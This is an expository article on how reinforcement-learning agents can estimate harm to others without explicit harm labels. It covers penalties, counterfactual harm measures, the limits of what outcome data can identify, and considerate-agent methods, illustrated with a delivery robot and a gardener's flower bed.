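# Learning to estimate harm to others without harm labels

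## Externalities, harm labels and what "without labels" can mean

Estimating harm to others without harm labels is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error. The system is trained to increase a numerical score, which usually measures little besides performance on the task. Damage to other people or machines does not affect the score unless somebody includes it. Designers commonly do this by specifying which outcomes are harmful and how harmful they are, or by having people judge examples, and training then penalises the system for the harm. Alternatively, the system can learn its own internal prediction of the harm it causes, using signals that nobody prepared as harm labels. Proposals of this kind differ greatly in what they assume, and some need more outside information than the phrase "without labels"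 suggests.

### Agents, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called an *agent*. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) defines a policy as a mapping from states to a distribution over actions, so in a given state an agent may take one action 70 per cent of the time and another the rest of the time. The *return* is the sum of future rewards, with a discount factor that reduces the weight of later ones. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

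In a simple example, a delivery robot has to get past a gardener's flower bed. It earns a reward of 5 by crossing the bed and 3 by going round. Half the time the gardener has planted the bed, and crossing leaves her 4 worse off than if the robot had gone round. The rest of the time the bed is empty and crossing does her no harm. Each delivery involves a single choice, so reward and return are the same number.

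A *policy gradient* method improves the policy directly. It runs the agent for N episodes, records the actions and the return $R_i$ of each episode, and moves the policy's parameters θ along an estimate of the slope of expected return:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action a in state s. As the robotics text *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, the update makes actions that lead to high returns more probable and actions that lead to low returns less so. High and low need a yardstick, and in practice most methods replace the raw return with the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. A robot that crosses on half its trips earns 4 on average. Crossing has an advantage of +1 and going round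 an advantage of −1, so training pushes the robot towards crossing every time. The gardener's loss appears nowhere in this calculation.

In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several agents act in one environment, often learning at the same time, and each agent's actions affect the rewards the others can get. The gardener could be one of these agents, with her own reward for flowers. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety is harder to specify in these settings because the constraints on different agents are coupled. For example, whether one robot's route is safe can depend on where the others are going.

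### Externalities and side effects

Economists would call the gardener's loss an externality. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) uses the traditional example of a polluter who weighs the direct costs and profits of production but ignores the costs to people near the smokestack, so the private cost is lower than the social cost. A learning agent's reward corresponds to the costs and profits the polluter weighs, so an externality is an effect of the agent's action on others that its reward does not include. An externality can be negative, which is what we call harm, or positive, as when one firm's research adds to knowledge that other firms use.

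Much of the work on safe agents is about *side effects* rather than externalities, and the two ideas overlap but are not the same. The textbook section *13.10 Social Impact* defines a side effect as an unintended consequence of an agent's action. Its example is a delivery robot, which should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats but may be unable to avoid running over ants outdoors. A side effect in this sense need not harm anyone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls avoiding side effects "a proxy for the thing we really care about: avoiding negative externalities", and adds that an agent has no reason to avoid a change that everybody welcomes.

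The proxy can err in both directions, by counting harmless changes and by missing harmful ones. Wheel tracks on a gravel path are a side effect that may bother no one. A route planner that deliberately cuts through a flower bed harms the gardener, though the damage is hardly unintended. An agent trained to leave the world undisturbed would try to avoid leaving the tracks, while an agent that estimates externalities would need information about the people who use the path.

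Amodei and colleagues point out that it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every possible disruption. In their example, a robot must carry a box across a room with a vase in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase can attach a negative reward to breaking it, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage the walls. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so the agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. The delivery robot, which gains 2 by crossing the bed, would also cross it for a gain of 0.01.

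### Three forms of explicit label

An explicit harm label is a value, supplied from outside the agent, for how harmful an outcome or action is. The simplest source is a *harm function*, a rule that computes harm from what happened in the environment, for example by multiplying the number of crushed plants by their price. Once the designer has written the rule, it labels every event without further work, including events the designer never looks at. However, the labels leave out any harm the designer forgot to include in the rule.

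A *cost signal* in a constrained problem is a label with a limit attached. The environment sends the agent a cost c alongside the reward r, and the designer sets a threshold d. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the agent's goal as maximising expected return while expected cost stays below the threshold:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

The cost may mark entry into an unsafe state or measure the damage done there. Often it is just the output of a harm function, used in a new way during training. The limit applies to an average, so individual cases can still be bad. With a limit of 1 per delivery, a robot that cannot see whether the bed is planted can cross on half its trips, flatten the gardener's plants on one trip in four, and still meet the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish this average limit from an instantaneous constraint,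 which must hold at every step and is harder to learn under. Designers often enforce instantaneous constraints with a separate filter that blocks unsafe actions.

A limit and a penalty are closely related. The standard way to solve the constrained problem multiplies the cost by a number λ, the *penalty weight*, and subtracts it from the reward. For any fixed λ the agent then faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with reward

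$$r_\lambda = r - \lambda c$$

and λ acts as the price of a unit of harm. Many algorithms adjust that price during training, raising it when the cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when there is slack.

The remaining form of label is a *judgement*, in which a person or another model rates an outcome or says which of two outcomes is worse. Judgements can cover harms that nobody managed to write into a rule, but they are slow to collect. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that asks the people in an office whether it has thrown away anything of theirs, and they expect such checks to be infrequent. To extend a limited number of judgements to more cases, developers of language models train cost models to imitate them.

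### The robot under a penalty

Suppose the designer does supply a correct harm function, which assigns 4 to crossing a planted bed and 0 to everything else. The effect of the penalty then depends on what the robot can see.

A robot that cannot tell whether the bed is planted faces an expected harm of 2 each time it crosses. Crossing is worth 5 − 2λ to it and going round is worth 3, so it goes round only when λ exceeds 1. A robot that can see whether the bed is planted can choose differently in each case. When the bed is planted, crossing is worth 5 − 4λ, so the robot goes round once λ exceeds 0.5. When the bed is empty, crossing is worth 5, so the robot crosses however large λ is.

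| Robot | Penalty weight | Behaviour | Average reward | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the bed | below 1 | always crosses | 5 | 2 |
| Cannot see the bed | above 1 | always goes round | 3 | 0 |
| Sees the bed | below 0.5 | always crosses | 5 | 2 |
| Sees the bed | above 0.5 | spares planted beds, crosses empty ones | 4 | 0 |

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing polluters by an amount equal to the cost of the harm to others, as Helbling recounts. For the robot that means λ = 1. With this weight, the sighted robot achieves the highest joint total it can for the two parties, 4 per delivery. The robot that cannot see the bed is exactly indifferent at λ = 1, and its joint total is 3 whichever way it goes. No λ can raise this to 4. So the penalty weight matters less here than whether the robot can tell a harmful crossing from a harmless one. A robot whose learned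 harm estimate captures only the average harm of crossing is in the same position as the robot that cannot see the bed.

Pigou's tax requires someone to know that the harm to the gardener is 4. Helbling also describes Ronald Coase's 1960 alternative, in which the affected parties bargain. On a planted day, going round costs the robot's owner 2 and saves the gardener 4, so both are better off if she pays the owner any amount between 2 and 4 to go round. Her offer would also be evidence of harm, obtained without a labeller. But this works only if property rights are clear, bargaining is cheap, and neither side has uncertainty or private knowledge. For example, the gardener cannot make an offer if she doesn't know that a robot is coming.

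### Four grades of "without labels"

In the weakest sense of "without labels", the designer supplies a harm function, and only the individual cases go without hand-made labels. The proposal called Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence (ESAI) is an example. In *Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence via Differentiable Internal Alignment Embeddings*, Rathva, Srivastava and Mishra (2025) describe agents that learn an internal vector meant to track predicted harm to others. They assume a harm signal that can be computed from every transition, and they state that ESAI "does not learn what constitutes harm". On a strict reading, this approach is not label-free, because a harm function is a way of providing explicit labels. A designer who has the function could also subtract λ times its output from the reward, without learning an estimate. Rathva and Mishra (2026), in *Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence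 for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, list that plain penalty among the comparisons they have yet to run. A learned estimate could still be useful, for instance by forecasting harm before it happens or by replacing the function in deployment, where nobody may be able to compute it.

A stronger sense of "without labels" removes the harm function but still gives the agent information about what others want. *Be Considerate*, by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, gives the acting agent a probability distribution over other agents' value functions. A value function gives the return that someone can expect from a given state onwards. In the basic version, the agent finishes its task before the others act. It then receives an extra reward equal to the average value that others would get from the state it leaves behind, weighted by a "caring coefficient". If the coefficient is zero,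 the agent ignores everyone else. Because the basic version also rewards the agent for helping people, the paper adds a variant that caps each value at its level in the initial state, so the agent loses reward for making others worse off but gains nothing extra for making them better off.

Nobody in that scheme has marked any action as harmful, but the gardener's value function falls by 4 when the robot flattens her plants, which provides the information a label would have carried. Whether this counts as "without labels" depends on where the value function came from. The designer can read off a simulated gardener's reward, but somebody would have to infer a real gardener's reward from her behaviour or ask her about it.

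Other methods rely only on a *structural assumption*, a general claim about what harm tends to look like that makes no reference to anyone's preferences. One example is the assumption that an agent should keep options open. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work of this type, which considered how actions affect the agent's own future abilities. Amodei and colleagues discuss penalties on changing the environment and on *empowerment*, a measure of how precisely an agent can control what happens next. They give two examples of how penalizing empowerment can go wrong. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. An agent under a crude empowerment penalty might also destroy a vase to remove its option of breaking it later. Structural assumptions need no information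 about the gardener, so they can misjudge what harms her. For example, a rule against irreversible change would protect her weeds as well as her seedlings.

In the most extreme case, the robot has only a record of its own observations and actions. From this it can learn, perhaps very accurately, that crossing the bed flattens the plants, but not that flattened plants are worse. The record would look the same whether the gardener treasured the plants or planned to dig them in that afternoon, and no training procedure can distinguish two situations that produce identical data. Her later behaviour might distinguish them, for example if she replants the bed. But treating the replanting as a sign of loss requires an assumption about her, so the robot would no longer be learning from its record alone.

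### Three senses of counterfactual consistency

Harm involves comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, such as how the gardener would have fared if the robot had gone round. Agreement among predictions about what the agent did and what it could have done therefore looks like a natural substitute for labels. This agreement is usually called *counterfactual consistency*, but the term has three meanings in neighbouring fields, which differ greatly in how useful they are here.

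In causal inference, Y(a) denotes the outcome that would follow if the agent took action a. Under the consistency axiom, when the agent in fact takes a, the observed outcome Y equals Y(a). If the robot crossed and the gardener lost 4, then 4 is her loss under crossing. The axiom can fail when one name covers several actions. If "crossing" includes both driving between the rows and driving over the seedlings, her loss under crossing has no single value. The axiom lets an analyst use observed outcomes as evidence about potential ones, but it gives no information about what would have happened if the robot had gone round on a day when it crossed.

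A forecaster is consistent if its predictions match what then happens. Rathva and colleagues train their forecast network for this by reducing the squared distance between the internal vector it predicted for the action taken and the vector that resulted. This tests only the forecast for the action taken. A harm estimate compares that action with its alternatives, and the forecasts for those go untested until the agent tries them in a similar state. A forecaster can also be accurate about the wrong quantity. For example, a robot could learn to predict the wear on its own tyres almost perfectly, but that would not help the gardener.

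In research on language models, consistency means that a model's answers to a statement and to its negation should fit together logically. Contrast-consistent search looks for this pattern in a model's internal activations without labelled examples. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal examined how sensitive the technique is to harmful versus safe statements, and introduced a version that tests whether the internal representations stay consistent when a statement's polarity flips. Suppose such a probe gives 0.9 to "crossing the planted bed harms the gardener" and 0.1 to the denial. The two values add up to 1, but they would also do so if swapped, so this check alone cannot distinguish a probe that identifies harm correctly from one that reverses harmful and harmless. The check also compares two sentences rather than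 two actions, and a model could answer every such pair coherently without any estimate of what the gardener would have lost.

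## What a harm estimate has to measure, and what data can determine

A harm estimate compares two outcomes for the same person, only one of which happens. A definition of harm has to specify which unrealized outcome to use for the comparison, and an estimator needs a source of information about that outcome. Even unlimited records of what happened are usually not enough. When they aren't, methods that still produce an estimate add an assumption or use a simulator.

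### Harm as a comparison with a default action

The most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy is the *counterfactual comparative account*. It holds that an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. This leaves open what the agent would have done instead, so formal versions name a *default action*. Let Y(a) be how well off the person ends up if the agent takes action a, and let $a_0$ be the default. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, write the expected harm of a as

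$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; Y(a_0) - Y(a))\big]$$

The maximum is inside the expectation, so a gain in one case cannot cancel a loss in another. Suppose crossing an empty bed benefited the gardener by 4, because it loosened the soil and saved her some digging. Crossing would then leave her worse off by 4 on half the days and better off by 4 on the others. Its average effect on her would be zero, but its expected harm would be 2.

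Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the philosophical account into a statistical measure. They use a *structural causal model*, in which each variable is a fixed function of its causes and a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. To find the harm after an event, one first infers which noise values probably lay behind what happened. One then replaces the action with the default, keeps the noise, and recomputes the outcome. For a context x, an action a and an observed outcome y, the harm is

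$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P\big(Y(a_0)=y^* \mid a,x,y\big)\,\max\{0,\; U(a_0,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

where Y now stands for the outcome itself and U is the affected person's utility. Averaging h over the possible outcomes gives the harm to expect before acting.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Out of 100 patients, treatment 1 cures 60 and does nothing for the other 40, of whom 20 recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 and kills 20, of whom 10 would have recovered without it. Both treatments leave 80 survivors, but treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10 people. The totals are equal because treatment 2 also saves 40 people who would otherwise have died, compared with 30 for treatment 1.

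This illustrates a general theorem in the paper that the gain in expected utility over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility accepts one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit, so it is indifferent between these treatments. Richens and colleagues make it prefer treatment 1 by subtracting λh from the utility. This λ differs slightly from the robot's penalty weight because the utility here is the affected person's, so her losses already count once when λ is zero. The robot's reward does not take the gardener into account at all.

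Penalising variable outcomes is not a substitute for penalising harm. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, and it cancels the investment once its weight on variance exceeds 0.0032. It treats market swings that would have happened anyway as its own doing. The trade causes no harm compared with leaving the investment alone, so an assistant that puts enough weight on harm chooses it.

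### Objectives that score only what happened

An objective is *factual* if it depends only on the context, the action and the outcome that followed. Ordinary reward is factual, and so is a harm function or a human rating based only on what happened. Richens and colleagues prove that for any factual objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which an agent maximising that objective may cause needless harm, even if it is then retrained. Harm is needless if another action would have been less harmful and at least as good for the person on average. The theorem requires at least two actions besides the default, and a person whose preferences depend to some degree on outcomes and not only on the agent's action.

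The two treatments show that this problem affects explicit labels as well as learned estimates. A designer who knows that treatment 2 kills some patients could score a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1, and the agent would then choose treatment 1. Suppose the mechanisms then swap, so that treatment 1 kills some patients and treatment 2 fails to work in some. With either treatment, 80 in 100 patients still survive. The agent retrains on data that look the same as before, keeps choosing treatment 1, and kills people who would have recovered.

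The theorem doesn't show how common such changes are. Richens and colleagues prove that maximising utility minus λh never leads to needless harm in this sense, whatever the change, but the agent has to know the causal model of the changed environment. After the swap, it would need to know that the mechanisms had swapped, which it couldn't learn from survival rates.

Richens and colleagues applied the measure to doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. They used a model, fitted to a meta-analysis of randomised trials, that predicts the reduction in symptoms at each daily dose, and took a dose of zero as the default. The dose with the highest expected benefit was 19.3 mg a day, and a harm weight of 100 lowered the best dose to 17.3 mg. Compared with the 19.3 mg dose, giving up 0.2 per cent of the benefit halved the expected harm, and giving up 2 per cent cut it by 90 per cent.

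These figures come from the fitted model, not from a count of patients who did worse on the drug than they would have without it. The model assumes that a patient's outcomes at two doses share the same random coefficients and the same noise, and trial averages cannot confirm this assumption.

Penalizing variance also led to lower doses in the original model. Richens and colleagues then made the outcomes of untreated patients much more variable, with the variability shrinking as the dose rose. In the altered model, the variance penalty led to a dose that was both worse on average and more harmful.

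### A rival account, and cases that divide the two

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern proposed a competing causal account in 2022. As Richens and colleagues summarise its simplest form, an action harms a person if it leaves her below a default level of utility and the agent could have left her better off by acting otherwise. The default here is a level of well-being instead of an action. The accounts agree when the robot flattens a healthy bed, but they can disagree when it fails to help. The table assumes the robot has only two options in each case.

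| Case | Gardener ends at | Harm, given a default action | Harm, given a default level of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot crosses a healthy planted bed | −4 | Yes, if the default is going round | Yes |
| Robot passes a bed dying of drought, which it could have watered | −4 | No, if the default is passing by | Yes |
| Robot that normally waters the bed, for a gain of 3, skips a day | 0 | Yes, if the default is its normal routine | No |

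Whether failing to water the bed is a harm seems to depend on whether the robot had a duty to water it. Neither account determines whether it did, so the designer has to decide by choosing the default action or the default level.

Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo, and a negligent medical decision with standard clinical practice. Penalties on side effects often use inaction as the default. A badly chosen default can hide harm. If the robot has always crossed the bed and the designer takes its usual route as the default, crossing never counts as harmful.

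*Preemption* is a problem for both accounts in their simplest forms. Suppose the robot flattens the bed at noon, and a second robot was on its way to do the same at one o'clock. If the first robot had gone round, the gardener would have lost her plants anyway, so both the formula and the simplest form of the rival account give zero harm, even though the first robot destroyed the plants. A common remedy in the theory of causation is to hold fixed the fact that the second robot never reached the bed, and then ask whether the plants would have survived if the first robot had gone round. Richens and colleagues argue that the known counterexamples to the comparative account are all causal puzzles of this kind, and they offer a more complicated, path-dependent version of their measure.

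The problem matters in practice when many agents learn together. If two robots cross the bed one after the other every day, the gardener would lose her plants even if one of them went round. The simple formula therefore assigns each robot zero harm, although the gardener loses 4.

Richens and colleagues also object that the rival account classifies some harmless actions as harmful, and that it is intractable except in simple models with few variables. These criticisms come from a competitor, but tractability matters for learned estimates because an agent has to compute its estimate many times during training.

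### What outcome data leave open

Suppose everyone agrees on the default, and that outcomes are simply good or bad. Outcomes are good for 60 per cent of people under the action and for 50 per cent under the default. A perfect randomised trial would establish both rates and the average improvement of 10 points. It would not establish how many people the action harms, because nobody in the trial receives both. Two very different populations fit the same results:

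| Of 100 people | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome either way | 50 | 10 |
| Good only under the action | 10 | 50 |
| Good only under the default | 0 | 40 |
| Bad outcome either way | 40 | 0 |

The action harms nobody in population A and 40 people in population B, and any number in between is also possible. The share harmed cannot exceed 40 per cent, because only 40 people in 100 have a bad outcome under the action. A larger trial would measure the 60 and 50 per cent rates more precisely, but it would not narrow this range. The same problem applies to the two treatments. If 80 per cent of patients survive with treatment and 50 per cent survive without it, the treatment could harm anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent of them. We can tell the two treatments apart only because the example specifies how they work.

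Bellot and colleagues similarly conclude that someone who sees only an AI system's behaviour and its results can put bounds on how much harm the system expects to cause, but generally cannot determine the exact amount.

More information about each person can narrow the range. Suppose the population consists of two equally large groups that the agent can tell apart. In one, outcomes are always good under the action and good 40 per cent of the time under the default, so the action harms nobody. In the other, outcomes are good 20 per cent of the time under the action and 60 per cent under the default, so the action harms between 40 and 60 per cent of the group. The overall rates are still 60 and 50 per cent, but the share harmed must now lie between 20 and 30 per cent. Seeing whether the bed is planted helps the robot in the same way. Once the agent can see every relevant difference, prediction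 is enough to determine the harm exactly, but this is rarely realistic when the harm depends on people's circumstances.

### Assuming a correlation

One way to get a single number is to make an assumption about how the two outcomes are related. Li, Wu and Shi (2026) do this for sequential decisions in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They define the *harm rate* of an action as the probability, given the person's current state, that its outcome is worse than the outcome of a reference action would have been. The harm rate measures how often harm happens, and a separate *harm value* measures its size.

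A small made-up example shows the trade-off between total outcome and harm. Four patients each face a choice between surgery and medication at two points in time. Surgery at both points gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery at only the first point gives a total of 29 and lowers the harm rate to a quarter.

To estimate the harm rate from recorded decisions, Li and colleagues need two main assumptions. One is that there are *no unmeasured confounders*, meaning that nothing missing from the records influences both the choice of action and what follows. If doctors avoided operating on frail patients and the records omitted frailty, surgery would look better than it is. The other assumption is a *copula*, a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. With a Gaussian copula and normally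 distributed outcomes, the harm rate of action a against reference action a′ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(a') - r(a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{a'}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right)$$

where r is the mean outcome in the given state, σ its standard deviation, ρ the correlation between the two outcomes, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The records can supply every quantity except ρ, which the analyst has to choose.

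The choice matters a great deal. Take an action that improves the average outcome by 1, with a standard deviation of 1 under both actions:

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the individual difference | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 24% |
| −0.9 | 1.95 | 30% |

The data are the same in all three rows, but the correlation between each person's outcomes under the two actions differs. With a correlation of 0.9, people who do well under one action do well under the other, and nearly everyone gains close to 1. With a correlation of −0.9, the action helps people who do badly under the reference action and hurts many of the others.

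Li and colleagues sensibly recommend trying a range of values for ρ, but this does not cover all of the uncertainty, because the Gaussian shape is also an assumption. If the average outcome is 0 under the reference action and 1 under the action being assessed, anyone that action harms must score below 0.5 under it or above 0.5 under the reference. About 31 per cent of people fall into each group, so the harm rate can be at most about 62 per cent, and some ways of pairing the outcomes reach that figure. No value of ρ in the Gaussian formula gives more than about 31 per cent.

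Training then has two stages. The first estimates the means and variances by regression, computes a harm rate for each recorded decision, and subtracts β times that rate from the recorded outcome, where β serves as the penalty weight. The second runs *fitted Q-iteration*, an ordinary learning algorithm, on the altered records. This algorithm repeatedly fits a function that predicts the altered outcome plus the best value obtainable from the next state onwards, and the learned policy picks the action with the highest prediction. Li and colleagues prove bounds on how far the policy falls short of the best one, both in overall utility and in harm. The proofs assume that the estimated harm rate approaches the true one as data accumulate. If ρ is wrong, the estimate approaches a different number, and the bounds do not apply to actual harm.

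The experiments used two simulated environments, one linear and one nonlinear, with 1,000 individuals over 20 steps. The method caused the least average harm in both, much less than a policy that ignored harm, a random policy or the policy that generated the data. Its outcomes were second best. Raising β reduced harm further but made outcomes slightly worse.

The second test used HIV treatment records for 8,916 synthetic patients, with 60 monthly measurements each. The policy that ignored harm had an estimated outcome of 6.063 and a harm rate of 0.268. Across three values of β and three of ρ, the harm-aware policies had harm rates between 0.065 and 0.130, which were 51 to 76 per cent lower than that policy's, and their outcomes were 6 to 19 per cent lower.

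These harm rates are estimates calculated with the same formula, not observed harms. The table of results is also weak evidence that the choice of ρ hardly matters. Li and colleagues tried only 0, 0.5 and 1, and they report identical harm rates for the comparison policies at all three values, although under the formula these rates would normally change with ρ.

### Reusing the disturbance that occurred

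The outcome of an event gives the agent some information about the hidden circumstances. *Counterfactual World Models (2026)* examines whether a *world model*, a network that predicts what follows from an action, can use this information. In its running example, an unseen current pushes a boat travelling on a chosen heading. A model can learn from past trips where the boat ends up on average for each heading. But judging harm would require knowing where the boat would have ended up on another heading in the same current.

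The paper proves that training on recorded transitions cannot by itself determine what a different action would have produced in the same case. Suppose action a produces an outcome U, a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Action a′ would have produced U in one possible world and 1 − U in another. The records have the same distribution in both worlds, because each action's outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But if action a yields 0.9, a′ would have yielded 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second.

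More data or a larger network does not remove the ambiguity. A generative model that infers the hidden noise and replays it under another action does not remove it either, because relabeling the noise separately for each action leaves every prediction about recorded transitions unchanged.

What the paper adds is an assumption about physics. If the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, then over a short enough time the effect of switching actions is nearly the same whatever the disturbance was. The alternative outcome is then approximately

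$$\hat{y}(a') = y + \mu(a') - \mu(a)$$

where y is the observed outcome and μ(a) is the model's average prediction for action a. Suppose the model predicts that heading east takes the boat 10 metres east, and it actually ends up 10 metres east and 3 metres north. If the prediction for heading north is 10 metres north, the corrected estimate is 13 metres north. The method needs no further training. The relative error, measured against the variation that the disturbance causes, shrinks with the square of the time step.

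In four simulated environments, the model explained 38–46 per cent of the variance in the true alternative outcomes without the correction and 86–96 per cent with it. The correction failed when a hidden fault violated the assumption by scaling the commands to a simulated robot hand. The corrected predictions were then worse than always guessing the average, while the uncorrected model still explained 41–42 per cent of the variance. Recorded data can reveal some violations of the assumption, for instance when outcomes vary much more under one action than under another, but cannot confirm that it holds.

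The formula is also limited as a way to estimate harm, because the difference between the observed outcome and the corrected alternative is always μ(a) − μ(a′), the average effect of the action. If the outcome is the gardener's well-being, the estimated harm is therefore the same for every crossing. For the robot that cannot see the bed, the model predicts −2 for crossing and 0 for going round. After a crossing that lowered her well-being by 4, the formula estimates that her well-being would have been −2 had the robot gone round. After a harmless crossing, it estimates +2. The estimated harm is 2 both times, and the true values are 4 and 0. The method assumes that hidden circumstances don't change the effect of an action, but whether the bed is planted changes the effect of crossing.

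The correction is more promising for physical quantities that determine harm indirectly, such as a boat's position. If it places the boat 13 metres north, where a swimmer was, the agent can conclude that heading north would have hit the swimmer on this occasion. But the agent needs a separate way of knowing that hitting swimmers is harmful.

### A safe default when some violation is unavoidable

A simulator can supply the missing outcome by rerunning the same event with a different action. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, use this to train simulated vehicles under safety constraints such as keeping clear of obstacles. The usual approach raises the penalty weight until violations stop. If a vehicle sometimes starts out too fast and too close to an obstacle to brake in time, some violations are unavoidable, so the weight keeps growing and training becomes unstable.

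They therefore penalise only the part of a violation that the agent caused. A default policy, for example braking as hard as possible, supplies the comparison. Let G be the worst violation from the current moment on, with later violations discounted and positive values meaning that the vehicle breaks the constraint. The harm is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; G_{\text{agent}} - \max(0,\, \mathbb{E}[G_{\text{default}}])\big)\big]$$

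where the inner expectation covers what the default policy would have led to in the same circumstances. Training pushes this quantity towards zero. Suppose the vehicle hits a wall with severity 25 and full braking would have reduced this to 10. The agent incurs a harm of 15, and it would have incurred none by braking. If braking would have prevented the collision, the harm is the full 25. The inner maximum means that the agent only has to avoid violations, and need not match the safety margin of a very cautious default.

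Vaskov and colleagues considered the default utility of Beckers, Chockler and Halpern but decided that a default policy suited moving vehicles better. The right default utility would depend on the vehicle's state and dynamics, so the designer would have to compute it. With a default policy, the algorithm can estimate it by simulation. At each state the agent visits, the algorithm replays the recorded noise for four or five steps with the default policy in control, then uses a learned value function to estimate the utility of later steps.

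They tested one version that limits the size of harm and another that limits its probability. The tasks were driving a rover round a U-shaped track with uncertain friction and parking a tractor-trailer. The default policy could not avoid a violation from half of the rover's starting states and 22 per cent of the tractor-trailer's. The table gives the probability that a trained agent caused harm.

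| Training constraint | Rover | Tractor-trailer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | 5% | 11% |
| Probability of harm | 2% | 17% |
| Six methods that do not compare with the default at each state | 4–10% | 16–23% |

The best version had the lowest probability of harm in each environment, but which version was best differed between environments. Vaskov and colleagues attribute the weaker tractor-trailer result to the difficulty of achieving exactly zero harm, which requires exactly full braking in that environment. The extra computation lengthened training by 5 per cent for the rover and 25 per cent for the tractor-trailer.

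The quality of the agent's safety standard depends on the default policy. The tractor-trailer's default is to brake without changing the angle of its wheels, so a collision that only steering could have avoided need not count as harm. The method also starts with a hand-written constraint, which is a harm function, and a simulator whose noise the algorithm can observe. Both environments contain a single learning agent. Vaskov and colleagues note that with several agents, comparing each policy with one default may not be enough, and elements of the rival account might be necessary.

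## Signals that can stand in for harm labels

Most formulas for harm contain a term for how well off the affected person is. A robot without harm labels might estimate this from the person's goals or rewards, or by assuming that the person is like itself. Alternatively, it can leave the person's welfare out and protect something that people usually need, such as the ability to undo a change or to choose between several actions.

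Researchers developed most of these signals between 2018 and 2022 and tested them in *gridworlds*, small simulated rooms divided into squares. A similar experiment in 2025 added a bystander, and the results were less encouraging.

### Other people's expected future

In *Be Considerate*, the acting agent's reward for its last step includes the value that others can expect from the state s′ it leaves behind:

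$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

where $r_1$ is the agent's own reward, γ is the discount factor, P(V) is the probability it gives to the value function V, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the caring coefficients for itself and for others.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen where every action carries a penalty of 1. They compared it with an agent that ignores others and with an agent that plans as if it will do the next cook's task itself. Each cell of the table gives the extra steps for the acting agent, then for the next cook.

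| Scenario | Ignores others | Imagines doing the next task itself | Considers the next cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: an open fridge spoils the food | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut: the next cook has an allergy | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt: the next cook is short | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies: the next cook needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

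In the peanut scenario, cleaning the kitchen takes one extra step and disinfecting it takes two. An agent without an allergy has no reason to disinfect if it imagines only its own return. In the salt scenario, a tall agent that imagines its own return puts the salt on the top shelf, where the next cook needs an extra step to get it.

In these tests, the acting agent knew the next cook's true value function, so the results show how useful correct information is, but not how an agent could obtain it. If the distribution left out allergies, the agent would stop after cleaning, and the next cook still couldn't use the kitchen.

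The agent's behaviour also depends on the caring coefficients, which weight its own return and the expected return of others. With both set to 1 and no discounting, the agent maximises the sum of the two returns. In a second environment, agents needed a shared key to make a box. A small coefficient for others was enough to make the first agent return the key, and it lost little reward by doing so. With a much larger coefficient, it also carried extra materials to the factory for the second agent, and the two agents' average reward fell.

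Another of their examples resembles the gardener's problem. Agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path to the exit and loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. With a coefficient of 1 for agent 2, the acting agent walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it also builds a fence, which forces agent 3 to take the longer path. The acting agent loses 50 by building the fence. Agent 2 would lose only 20 if agent 3 crossed the garden once, but the acting agent counts that loss as 200.

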